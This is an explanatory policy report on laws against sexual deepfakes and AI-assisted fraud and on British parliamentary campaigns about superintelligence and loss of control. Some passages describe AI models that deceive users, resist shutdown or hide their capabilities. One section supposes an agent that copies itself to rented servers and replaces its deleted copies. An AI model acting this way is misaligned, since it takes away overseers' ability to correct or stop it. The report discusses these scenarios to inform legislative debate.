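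| United States, TAKE IT DOWN Act | Publishing | 2 years; 3 years if the victim is a minor | May 2025 |
| Britain, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Creating or requesting | 6 months | February 2026 |
| Britain, Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Making or supplying the tool | 3 years | June 2026 |
| Canada, Bill C-16 | Distributing, or threatening to | 10 years | July 2026 |

The table gives maximum sentences, which courts seldom impose, and the offences are not always equivalent. In Britain, a teenager who makes a deepfake picture and keeps it risks six months in prison, while Canada's new offence applies only if he distributes the picture or threatens to.

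A 2024 EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes where this is likely to cause serious harm. From 2 December 2026, an amendment to the EU's AI Act bans AI systems and practices that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

### What platforms and chatbot companies must do

The American and British laws also give websites 48 hours to remove a picture after a complaint, because prosecuting the person who posted it does not take it off the internet.

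In the United States, the duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly host material from their users, and to those that regularly publish intimate images without consent. Email is exempt. The criminal part of the Act took effect immediately, but platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a complaints procedure (National Law Review, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, can seek civil penalties from platforms that do not comply.

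The British government announced its own 48-hour rule in February 2026, after a campaign by survivors of image abuse and groups such as the End Violence Against Women Coalition (*Campaign win tech platforms must remove abusive images within 48 hours*, 2026). Search engines must also stop listing the images, the minister Lord Hanson told the opposition in a letter (*Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026). A company that fails to comply could face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, or Ofcom, the communications regulator, could get the company's service blocked in Britain.

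DSIT's human rights memorandum, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), describes the British duty on platforms as a duty to have "proportionate systems and processes". A platform would therefore not automatically be in breach if it missed one image, though it probably would be if it missed them repeatedly.

The Online Safety Act regulates search engines and services on which users share material with each other, and a chatbot that makes a picture for one person does not clearly fit either category. In a Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, a peer complained that some AI companies claimed to be search services, and so fully covered by the Act, while others argued the opposite.

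On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produced certain content. The government preferred to extend the existing regulation, according to the law firm RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). The final Act does this by letting the technology secretary bring any internet service that can produce AI-generated content under the Online Safety Act, to reduce harm from illegal AI content or from the use of AI to commit "priority offences", the crimes that the Online Safety Act treats as most serious.

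This power lets ministers make rules later, so chatbot companies have no new duties until a minister uses it. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* notes that the proposed amendment would have let ministers alter any provision of the Online Safety Act in relation to illegal AI-generated content. Normally, Parliament would have to pass another bill to do that.

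### A faked image from complaint to removal

Suppose that Priya Shah, a teacher, finds a faked nude picture of herself on a large social network.

If she lives in Ohio, she uses the complaints form that the network must offer. She signs the request, gives her contact details and enough information for the company to find the picture, and briefly states that she believes in good faith that it was posted without her consent. She does not have to know who made it. The company must remove the picture within 48 hours of receiving a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". She may well have to complain again about a cropped version, because it is not identical.

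If the company ignores her, she can tell the FTC, but the Act does not let her sue the company. The police can separately investigate the person who posted the picture. A prosecutor would need to prove that he published it knowingly, which is difficult if he used an anonymous account from another country.

If Shah lives in Leeds, she also reports the picture to the network, whose systems should remove it within 48 hours under the new duty. Ministers promised that victims would have to report an image only once, according to the law firm JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images* (2026). To make this possible, the Act requires ministers to designate a registry, such as the existing Revenge Porn Helpline, to give internet companies information about known images. The registry can use hashes, which are digital fingerprints that let a company recognise a picture without storing it.

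The police in Leeds have more people to pursue. The man who typed the request committed one offence when he sent it and another when he posted the picture. The app's developer may have committed a third. After a conviction, the court can order the offender to delete his copies and must give reasons if it decides not to, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

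### Over-removal, enforcement and help for victims

Miers agrees that sexual images made or shared without consent do serious harm, but calls the TAKE IT DOWN Act "a weapon of mass censorship". The Act's wording partly supports her fear. A company that wrongly keeps a picture up risks an FTC penalty, but the Act protects it from lawsuits if it wrongly removes one in good faith and the circumstances made the picture look unlawful. With two days to decide, a cautious company will delete the picture. The Act gives the person who posted it no procedure for getting it restored, and sets no specific penalty for a false complaint. Trump did not reassure critics when he told Congress in March 2025 that he intended to use the law himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online than he was.

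The Act does contain some limits. A complaint must be signed and must concern an intimate image, so an ordinary insult or an unflattering cartoon does not qualify. The FTC can act only if a platform fails to "reasonably comply". Supporters can also argue that a platform can restore a lawful picture later but cannot recall a faked one that people have already copied. This is a good argument for a short deadline, but a less convincing one for leaving out an appeal, which would do victims little harm if the picture stayed down in the meantime.

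Enforcement is a more practical worry. The American removal duty took effect only in May 2026, and the British offence of supplying a nudification tool took effect a month later, so there has been little time for test cases. British ministers can threaten foreign companies with fines and blocking, and the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) points out that people who fail to comply with the takedown regime can face personal criminal liability. These penalties are less of a threat to the operators of a small website with no British staff or revenue, and blocking the site may only send its users to other sites.

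Canada's parliament heard the fullest discussion of what victims need. Over four weeks in the autumn of 2026, the House of Commons status of women committee heard from dozens of witnesses on how AI affects women, including through deepfakes, domestic abuse and medical bias. Anuradha Dugal of Women's Shelters Canada said abusers could fake recordings to make a woman look like a bad mother, according to Head Topics' *MPs Told AI Worsens Domestic Abuse, Deepfakes and Medical Gender Bias*, which draws on a Canadian Press report of 29 November.

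Several witnesses wanted Canada to criminalise the creation of sexual deepfakes, as Britain has. Mitzie Hunter of the Canadian Women's Foundation said this would make it possible to step in before anyone distributed the images. Blair Attard-Frost of the University of Alberta wanted to require AI companies to show, before releasing their systems, that they had tested them and protected them against such uses.

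Suzie Dunn, a law professor at Dalhousie University, doubted that every victim wanted a criminal case. Some just want the picture taken down, without going through a trial. She recommended British Columbia's civil resolution tribunal, which is cheap, does not require a lawyer and has handled hundreds of intimate image cases since January 2024. She said that elsewhere in Canada, only Quebec offered a comparable way to get images taken down quickly.

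British Columbia has the quickest remedy of any province, but it may not apply to some of the newest fakes. According to privacylawyer.ca, the province's definition of an intimate image would not have covered the wholly AI-made pictures of Swift.

Rosel Kim of the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund raised a related doubt about C-16, asking how a judge would treat a sexual deepfake with one obviously false feature, such as a third eye. The image could humiliate the victim even though no viewer would mistake it for a photograph. The American offence probably wouldn't cover it either, because a reasonable person could tell it from a real image.

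The government has responded to the complaint about slow removal with two more bills. C-34 would give platforms a duty of care to their users and put them under a new regulator. C-36 would let people require companies to delete deepfakes. Neither had become law when the hearings took place. Until they do, a court can imprison someone under the new federal law for distributing an image of a Canadian woman, but she may have no quick way to get it taken down.

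### Fraud laws that rarely mention AI

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected a scam, but was then invited to a video call with people who looked and sounded like the finance chief and several colleagues. Hong Kong police later said that criminals had faked everyone else on the call using existing video and audio. The fakes gave orders and conversed little. The call convinced the employee, who then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million), and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

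The criminals used AI to deceive the employee, but existing laws covered the fraud. In England it would be fraud by false representation under the Fraud Act 2006, which carries up to ten years in prison whether the criminal uses a forged letter or a deepfake. American prosecutors could charge wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years. Legislators therefore had no gap to fill like the one in Canada's law on intimate images. The harder problem is catching the criminals and recovering the money.

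The FBI's internet crime centre reported in April 2025 that Americans and others who complained to it had lost $16.6 billion in 2024, a third more than the year before. Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre put losses there at just over A$2 billion in 2024, about a quarter less than in 2023. Both totals include scams that didn't use AI, and many victims never report a loss, so the totals don't measure how much money people have lost to cloned voices and faces. Australian losses fell while voice cloning was becoming cheaper, which suggests that better tools for criminals don't necessarily lead to higher losses everywhere.

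Britain's main response was to make banks refund people tricked into sending money to criminals. Parliament instructed the payments regulator in 2023 to require these refunds, and the rule took effect on 7 October 2024. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money normally share the cost, up to £85,000 a claim, which gives both a reason to stop suspicious payments. Victims can claim whether they were deceived by a cloned voice or a text message. Arup could not have claimed, because the rule covers only individuals, very small businesses and small charities, and only payments within the United Kingdom.

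The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also bans possessing or supplying "SIM farms" without a legitimate purpose. These devices hold many SIM cards, and criminals use them to send scam texts in bulk. The UK government's factsheet lists the ban under serious crime and lists only the chatbot power under AI harms. The Act comes closest to a law on AI-assisted fraud through that power. Fraud is a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, so a minister could use the power to make chatbot companies reduce the help their products give to scammers.

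Australia's Parliament passed a broader law, the Scams Prevention Framework Act, in February 2025. It allows ministers to designate industries, starting with banks, telephone companies and digital platforms, which must then prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams. The largest companies could face penalties of more than A$50 million. These duties also apply whether or not the scammer used AI.

American regulators and legislators have tried rules that specifically mention AI. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary. The next month, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices counted as "artificial" under a 1991 law, so callers generally needed consent before using them in such calls. The ruling made it easier to act against the people behind mass calls,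 but it will do little to deter someone already prepared to commit fraud.

In November 2025 Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which would raise the maximum penalties for several kinds of fraud committed with AI. Earlier that year impostors had used AI to imitate the voices of the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio. Heavier sentences might discourage some criminals, but to obtain them prosecutors would have to prove that a voice was AI-made, possibly from a phone call that nobody recorded. Under a general fraud law, they have to prove the deception but not how the voice was made.

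### Victim, act and remedy in a case of loss of control

These laws work because someone can identify a victim, an unlawful act and something to remove or repay. These are harder to identify when an AI agent copies itself from its developer's computers to rented servers in several countries and keeps running.

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the person in the picture signs a complaint, which must enable the platform to find the picture. When an AI agent escapes, nobody is in a similar position to complain, at least until it harms someone. The developer might be the first to know, but would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Finding the agent would also be harder, since under most definitions an operator who could locate every copy and have it deleted would not have lost control. A faked picture can spread widely, but only if people copy it, whereas an agent could replace its own deleted copies.

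The British offence of supplying a nudification tool looks like a promising model for defining the unlawful act, because it applies to a developer before any particular woman becomes a victim. The 2026 Act also bans AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material. But both provisions depend on what the developer built the system to do, and no company is likely to build a model to escape human control. A legislature could instead punish developers who fail to take all reasonable steps to keep control. A court would then have to decide which steps were reasonable. For a nudification app, they might include blocking requests to undress real people in photographs. No agreed list exists for a far more capable agent, and AISI has told the prime minister that it has no reliable evidence that current techniques would be adequate.

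The remaining option is to impose duties on companies before harm occurs, as California and the EU have begun to do. A duty to test models and stop development if the tests go badly requires a regulator with technical staff and access to the companies, and a decision about how much risk is acceptable.

An exchange in the House of Commons on 20 May 2026, three weeks after the Crime and Policing Act became law, showed the difference. An MP cited warnings that advanced AI could threaten human existence and asked what ministers would do beyond voluntary agreements, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, mentioned existing regulation of how people use AI, AISI's work and the new power over chatbots. Dodds then asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach, since AISI's pre-release tests had not prevented the Grok images. Narayan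 replied that a number of those images were already illegal.

He could cite a law in answer to Dodds, but not to the first MP. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* says the chatbot power concerns illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services for priority offences. Ministers could use it against a chatbot that undresses people in photographs or helps a fraudster write a script. It would not let them stop a company from training a model that the company might be unable to control.

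## The campaigns that put loss of control before lawmakers

Anneliese Dodds, the Labour MP who questioned a minister about the Grok images in May 2026, has also backed a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the statement and has been meeting British legislators to ask for their support. In 2023 the subject reached Parliament mainly through specialist committees and their witnesses. By early 2026 many more backbench MPs and peers were raising it, and ControlAI probably did more than any other group to cause this.

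Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide. ControlAI is a non-profit company in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a type of non-profit that may lobby freely. Its backers include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. The group campaigned for a ban on deepfakes before it turned to superintelligence.

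### From a first briefing to a draft bill

García Martínez leads ControlAI's work with British legislators. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she writes that the group started without contacts in Parliament and approached as many members as it could. Between September 2024 and February 2026 she gave 140 introductory briefings, usually with a colleague. Legislators attended 126 of them and sent only staff to the other 14. About two in five briefings were for MPs, a third were for peers, and the rest were for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

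Many of these people had never heard of the problem. García Martínez recalls that they were surprised to learn that when a model deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to.

ControlAI then asks the legislator to support its statement publicly. *Campaign Statement* notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called preventing extinction from AI a global priority. It praises the benefits of specialised AI, warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. ControlAI kept the word "extinction" even though MPs and aides who saw the wording early on predicted that nobody would sign anything containing it.

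One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what they could do, since it was possible to "go home very aware and still not know what to do". García Martínez now brings up practical steps earlier in the conversation. Some members have follow-up meetings about particular initiatives, and the group helps lawmakers "speak out publicly", as Miotti puts it in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026).

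The last step is to supply a legal text. ControlAI wrote a full bill with help from parliamentary lawyers, presented it to 10 Downing Street and invited any willing member to introduce it. It also helped to draft an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru proposed the amendment in March 2026. ControlAI also wrote the bill to ban superintelligence that Sobel introduced that September, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

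The British statement does not mention a ban, so a member could sign it because Labour's manifesto had promised regulation and still vote against Sobel's bill. The Canadian version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* asks Canada to negotiate an international agreement to prohibit superintelligent AI, which it defines as systems that can, among other things, "escape human oversight". This makes the ban easier to support, because few people would defend a system that is uncontrollable by definition. But the definition doesn't help a regulator decide whether a model still in training will meet it.

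### ControlAI's own figures

By August 2026, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* claimed that the group had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries. The table gives ControlAI's own figures, published on different dates in 2026.

| Country | People briefed | Supporters of its statement |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Over 150 parliamentarians, and the prime minister's office | Over 125 |
| Canada | Over 120 MPs and senators | Over 30 |
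| United States | Over 100 members of Congress and staff | – |
| Germany | Over 100 lawmakers together with Canada, by March | 1 named by April |

ControlAI's American total combines members of Congress with their staff. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza) shows that the group had met only 18 members of Congress, and staff from more than 90 offices. In Canada, where ControlAI reached its total in just over nine months, one MP signed on behalf of the whole Bloc Québécois. The Canadian page names only 12 other supporters, so the count of over 30 probably includes every Bloc MP. In April, the German version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* still contained the words "Canada should negotiate" in its call for a treaty, which suggests that the group was expanding too quickly to check its materials carefully.

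The British figures are more detailed, but they come from a post by the pseudonymous lgonza, a member of Torchbearer Community. That group works with ControlAI, and some ControlAI staff are among its founders and members. The post discloses these ties, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft. On 5 May 2026, ControlAI had 93 supporters at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses, which is between 6% and 7% of all MPs and peers. It had another 32 in the devolved legislatures. lgonza gives a higher share, 8.9% of "all parliamentarians", but this seems to count the devolved supporters without including the devolved legislatures in the total.

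### Who signed, and why

García Martínez says the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to find. The number rose steadily to between 40 and 50, and then supporters began introducing colleagues. It passed 100 in December 2025 and reached 125 by early May 2026. Growth then slowed, and in August ControlAI was still claiming "over 125".

The supporters come from most parts of British politics. They include the Conservative former culture secretary Sir John Whittingdale, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, Ellie Chowns of the Greens and Pete Wishart of the Scottish National Party. Viscount Camrose (Jonathan Berry) also signed. As AI minister in 2023, he had defended leaving AI to existing regulators. But by December 2025, according to City AM, he wanted binding global rules with "tripwires" that would require very powerful models to be tested and have off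 switches.

Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour defence secretary from 2006 to 2008, makes the fullest case for a ban in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He recalls that before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists feared the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and that the test went ahead after they calculated this was extremely unlikely. He argues that AI scientists cannot offer the same reassurance about superintelligence. He also points out that a nuclear weapon is an instrument that cannot improve or copy itself, or resist being switched off, while he expects superintelligent AI to be able to do all three.

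The comparison is useful, but it does not settle how likely a disaster is. The physicists of 1945 knew roughly what to calculate, but nobody has an agreed equation for an AI system that does not exist, so the lack of a reassuring result shows ignorance rather than a high risk. Browne considers that ignorance reason enough to stop. A treaty would have to work differently from nuclear arms control, which relies partly on inspectors tracking scarce uranium and plutonium. Inspectors could look for the large data centres that train frontier models, but a finished model is a file that people can copy.

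Other supporters had narrower concerns. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, told Ahmed for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026) that Britain was "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models". She wanted Britain to invest heavily in its own AI and to formally recognize superintelligence as a security threat. These aims are compatible if Britain builds narrower tools, but they would be harder to combine if the government joined the race to build frontier models.

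Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who served as a minister under three Labour prime ministers, relies on official warnings in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He cites the head of MI5's concern about autonomous AI that might evade human control, and AISI's warning of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" in a worst case. He sees a precedent in Britain's rules on in vitro fertilisation and its work on weapons treaties.

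### PauseAI and the open letters

PauseAI, an international volunteer network that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can show that they are safe. Its supporters hold protests, write to their representatives and ask to meet them. In August 2025 it published a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul summit safety commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing full details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The letter's complaint was much narrower than PauseAI's programme, and parliamentarians could agree with it without holding any view on extinction. Lord Browne signed both this letter and ControlAI's statement, so adding the groups' totals would count some people twice.

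On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, not to be lifted before there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed it. So did Prince Harry, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, according to The Independent's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. Lord Browne said it had over 800 prominent signatories. The institute had sought out supporters of President Trump.

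Russell denied that this was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and called it a demand for adequate safety measures. Whether it would differ from a ban in practice depends on the two conditions, and the statement did not say who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus or how governments would measure public support. A company could spend years trying to satisfy these conditions, so opponents could understandably treat the proposal as a ban.

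British legislators wrote to Burnham on 11 September 2026 to support Sobel's bill and to ask him to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. Stan reports that the signatories of the letter, which ControlAI published, included 15 former ministers and Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service. Just over 70 members signed this explicit request for a ban, fewer than the 93 at Westminster who had backed the milder statement by May.

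In July 2026 employees of AI companies took up a different idea, slowing down, in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In September the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also called for "pacing". In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti replied that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. He is right that a slower route to an uncontrollable system still leads to one. But extra time could help if researchers used it to find better methods of control or governments used it to agree a treaty, so his objection is strongest against a slowdown with no plan for using the time.

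### Company lobbying and election money

AI companies were meeting ministers while ControlAI was meeting backbenchers. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters in the British government's disclosures for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025. The technology department held 314 of them, about five a week. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry combined. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting across all departments.

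The count comes from ControlAI's allies and does not include what anyone said. Ministers also have ordinary reasons to talk to companies that build data centres or sell software to hospitals. Still, the imbalance is large, and the figures leave out informal contacts and meetings with special advisers.

American companies must report their spending on federal lobbying. Meta reported about $24 million for 2024, and OpenAI about $1.8 million. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported roughly $3 million. These sums cover all of a company's federal lobbying, including on tax and privacy, so they overstate the money spent on opposing AI safety laws. Anthropic has also lobbied for some rules on frontier models.

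Election money is more clearly about AI policy. Super PACs are American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. The best-funded one in this field, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. It favours light national rules and opposes having different laws in each state. Meta set aside $65 million for its own groups to spend on state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

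Miotti told City AM that companies were warning governments that regulation would "crush innovation", and that some of the same companies said AI could destroy humanity. Their economic argument still deserves an answer, because testing and paperwork cost money and small firms have fewer people to do them. Companies can also invest elsewhere, which matters to a British government that celebrated £31 billion in investment pledges from American technology firms in September 2025. That December, DSIT replied to the parliamentarians that existing regulators already covered AI and that the system could keep pace with the technology.

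How much a rule would slow growth depends on what it requires. Publishing a safety plan is cheap for a company that spends billions on computing, whereas a ban on the next generation of models could be very expensive. Supporters of a ban reply that specialised AI would supply most of the benefits. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, a Labour parliamentarian argues that a law aimed only at the most powerful systems would let "specialised and tool-like AI development thrive". But the most useful products of recent years, such as coding agents, have come from general models, and safety researchers worry about that same general ability.

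The industry's position also shifted in 2026. On 9 September OpenAI emailed congressional offices, urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to a Punchbowl News report cited in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A company can support a law in general and still lobby to weaken its clauses, so the text that OpenAI accepts will be better evidence of its position than the email.

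### How much of the concern is legislators' own?

ControlAI chooses which lawmakers to approach, explains the danger to them, writes the statement and offers legal drafting. It lists two House of Lords debates among its results. A sceptic could fairly say that the number of speeches on superintelligence partly reflects how many meetings ControlAI has held.

This argument has some merit. About half of the politicians who were briefed and did not already support the campaign declined to sign. lgonza ranks ControlAI at or near the top of nine British campaigns for speed of recruitment and rates its request as demanding. But asking a government to keep its own manifesto promise is not very demanding, especially for a Labour member. ControlAI also recruited fewer than 50 MPs in 16 months. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on the European Union, persuaded 87 MPs in about 12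 months, though its cause was far more familiar.

Constituents' emails did not create the support either. ControlAI tells visitors to its website that lawmakers joined partly because they had received thousands of messages, but lgonza estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers produced only five to ten signatures.

But briefing legislators is normal. Survivors of image abuse and women's organisations campaigned for the 48-hour removal rule, and that doesn't mean MPs were indifferent to deepfakes. ControlAI's supporters have also been open about the connection. Hunt names the group twice in his article, and the LabourList article quotes its statement and identifies it as the source. Some supporters were interested in the issue before ControlAI began its briefings. Lord Ravensdale, who signed the statement, opened a Lords debate on advanced AI in July 2023, more than a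 year before they started. And if about half of some 160 meetings led to a signature, at least a third of the 125 supporters must have joined without being persuaded at one.

American legislators have also voiced such fears at their own events. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Min's office, describes a 2026 House subcommittee roundtable with company executives and academics, where the conversation soon turned to whether AI could become a far bigger challenge than any other facing the country.

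Polls offer another check, since legislators who worry about AI may simply be reflecting their voters.

| Poll and sponsor | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | About 2,300 British adults | Whether developers should have to prove AI safe before release; whether to outlaw AI smarter than humans | 87% in favour; 60% in favour |
| Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, late 2024 | About 3,500 British adults | What would make people more comfortable with AI | 72% chose laws and regulation |
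| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | Whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% said never, or not until proven safe and controllable |
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | About 5,400 American adults | Whether they worried more that government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough | 58% not far enough; 21% too far |

The two polls that asked about superhuman AI came from organisations campaigning against it. Most people will agree that a product should be safe before it goes on sale, particularly if the question does not mention a downside. Pew was not campaigning and let respondents choose either side, so its result is better evidence that Americans want more regulation, though not that they want a ban.

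None of the four polls asked people to rank AI against the health service or the cost of living, a choice MPs face when deciding how to spend their time. Support for regulation may also have little to do with loss of control. In the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey, 58% of people said they had encountered deepfakes, and the same share said they had encountered financial fraud involving AI. Someone who wants tougher AI laws after a call from a cloned voice may not be thinking about superintelligence.

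## December 2025 to July 2026: British debates on superintelligence

In at least four debates and several oral questions between December 2025 and July 2026, MPs and peers asked what Britain would do about AI that people might be unable to control. Labour had won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. Ministers replied each time but never gave a date for a bill.

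### Chatbots, scams and extinction in 90 minutes

On 10 December 2025 Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating room where MPs cannot vote on the subject. The transcript is in Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament. Mohamed thanked two people from PauseAI for helping him prepare. He said the debate was about whether AI could directly harm or kill people, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or escape from human control.

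Mohamed promised MPs "the good, the bad and the potential end of the world". The good included AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. His first example of the bad was Anthropic's disclosure that a group backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to spy on about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. He then cited OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed signs of a mental health emergency each week, which he worked out at about 560,000 people. After discussing energy use and jobs, he said that scams using generative AI had risen by more than 450% in a year, but gave no source.

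Mohamed then turned to the risk of extinction. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton as putting the existential risk above 50% and read out the one-sentence warning of May 2023. Julie Minns, a Labour MP, spoke next. She said deaf constituents had told her that developers were designing AI sign language translators without involving the people who would use them. Mohamed agreed that developers should consult these users, then returned to superintelligence.

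Backbenchers get few chances to question a minister about AI, so they raise whatever matters to their constituents or interests them. Most had three minutes to speak. Jim Shannon of the Democratic Unionist Party described criminals in Northern Ireland who cloned relatives' voices to ask for emergency money. Chris Evans, a Labour MP, spoke about novelists whose books AI companies had used without payment. Mark Sewards, also Labour, had just shut down a chatbot version of himself that he had let a constituent build. He had found that tighter limits on what it could say made it safer but much less useful.

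Apart from Mohamed, only Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru spent most of his speech on advanced AI escaping control. He wanted Britain to bring the United States and China to a new safety summit and seek a global ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed that companies could develop it safely.

Some members did connect present harms with future ones. Shockat Adam, an independent, complained that the Online Safety Act had left out deepfake pornography and that Parliament was dealing with it years late. He overstated the omission, since the Act had covered sharing such images but not making them. Still, the delay gave him a reason to want an AI bill before the next problem spread. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, said most of the harms that MPs had described were old ones that AI made quicker and easier, so Parliament should regulate how people used it. He compared regulating the technology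 to regulating a wheel instead of a car. But he called future general AI "a whole new question", so his argument did not cover Mohamed's main fear.

Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, criticised the government for failing to say whether it would legislate. He also thought it naive to expect hostile states to obey international rules on AI.

Kanishka Narayan, the minister, agreed with Wrigley that the law should mostly apply at the point of use. He said the government would examine what more it could do about chatbots, and promised to look further at sign language and health advice. He gave Lake a list of international organisations and agreements through which Britain was working on AI security. He did not mention superintelligence, extinction or loss of control.

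### What the head of MI5 said

The next debate had a more official starting point. In his annual speech on threats on 16 October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said the agencies needed to consider future risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He also said he was choosing his words carefully because of the risk of hype, was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and was on the whole optimistic about technology. The House of Lords Library's briefing for peers quotes the passage in full, including these caveats.

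Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, quoted the warning in the question he put down for debate on 8 January 2026. According to Hansard (2026), he called superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity and thanked ControlAI for its help with his speech. He asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, to prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and to champion an international agreement to prohibit it. He also recommended *Ex Machina*, a film about a machine that does not let anyone switch it off, although McCallum had tried to avoid such comparisons.

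Other peers cited McCallum in later debates, usually without his caveats. His warning was useful to them because a minister could not easily dismiss the head of MI5 as a campaigner. But it is weak evidence of how likely loss of control is, since he said only that the agencies should be thinking about it. The Library's briefing also reported that experts agreed existing systems could not undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, AI systems would pose a significant risk.

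The briefing distinguishes two ways of losing control. In the active kind, an AI system works against the people supervising it, for example by hiding what it can do. In the passive kind, people stop supervising it properly because they trust it too much or it works too fast for them to follow.

Most speakers on 8 January had active loss of control in mind, but Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher (a peer who belongs to no party), raised a concern closer to the passive kind. The Ministry of Defence had just awarded the American company Palantir a £240 million contract to support operational decisions. She feared that Britain was coming to depend on foreign systems it could neither inspect nor stop using. Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green peer, doubted that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence. She worried that the AI flood warnings being trialled in Northumberland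 would be useless in a power cut like the one that had hit 45,000 Berlin households that week.

Lord Leong, replying for the government, agreed that advanced AI now mattered to national security. He praised AISI and mentioned a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems controllable. He neither accepted nor rejected Fairfax's three requests. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then asked whether regulating the use of AI gave its developers "a free pass". Leong said the government was still working out whether to regulate infrastructure, data or models, and that he personally thought it would be hard to cover everything in one bill.

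### Ten peers on a moratorium

Three weeks later, on 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked whether the government planned to propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI. Ten members spoke before the minister, most of them for about four minutes. The table summarises their speeches (Hansard, 2026). Because the House did not vote, the classification is an interpretation of the transcript.

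| Speaker | Main risk named | Remedy asked for | View of a moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Hunt (Labour) | Irreversible loss of control, especially over military systems and infrastructure | Safeguards during development; an international agreement, with Britain taking the lead | For |
| Baroness Neville-Jones (Conservative) | Loss of control leading to catastrophe | A consultation; a duty on researchers to tell government what they are doing; company reporting and audits | Desirable, but impossible while President Trump is in office |
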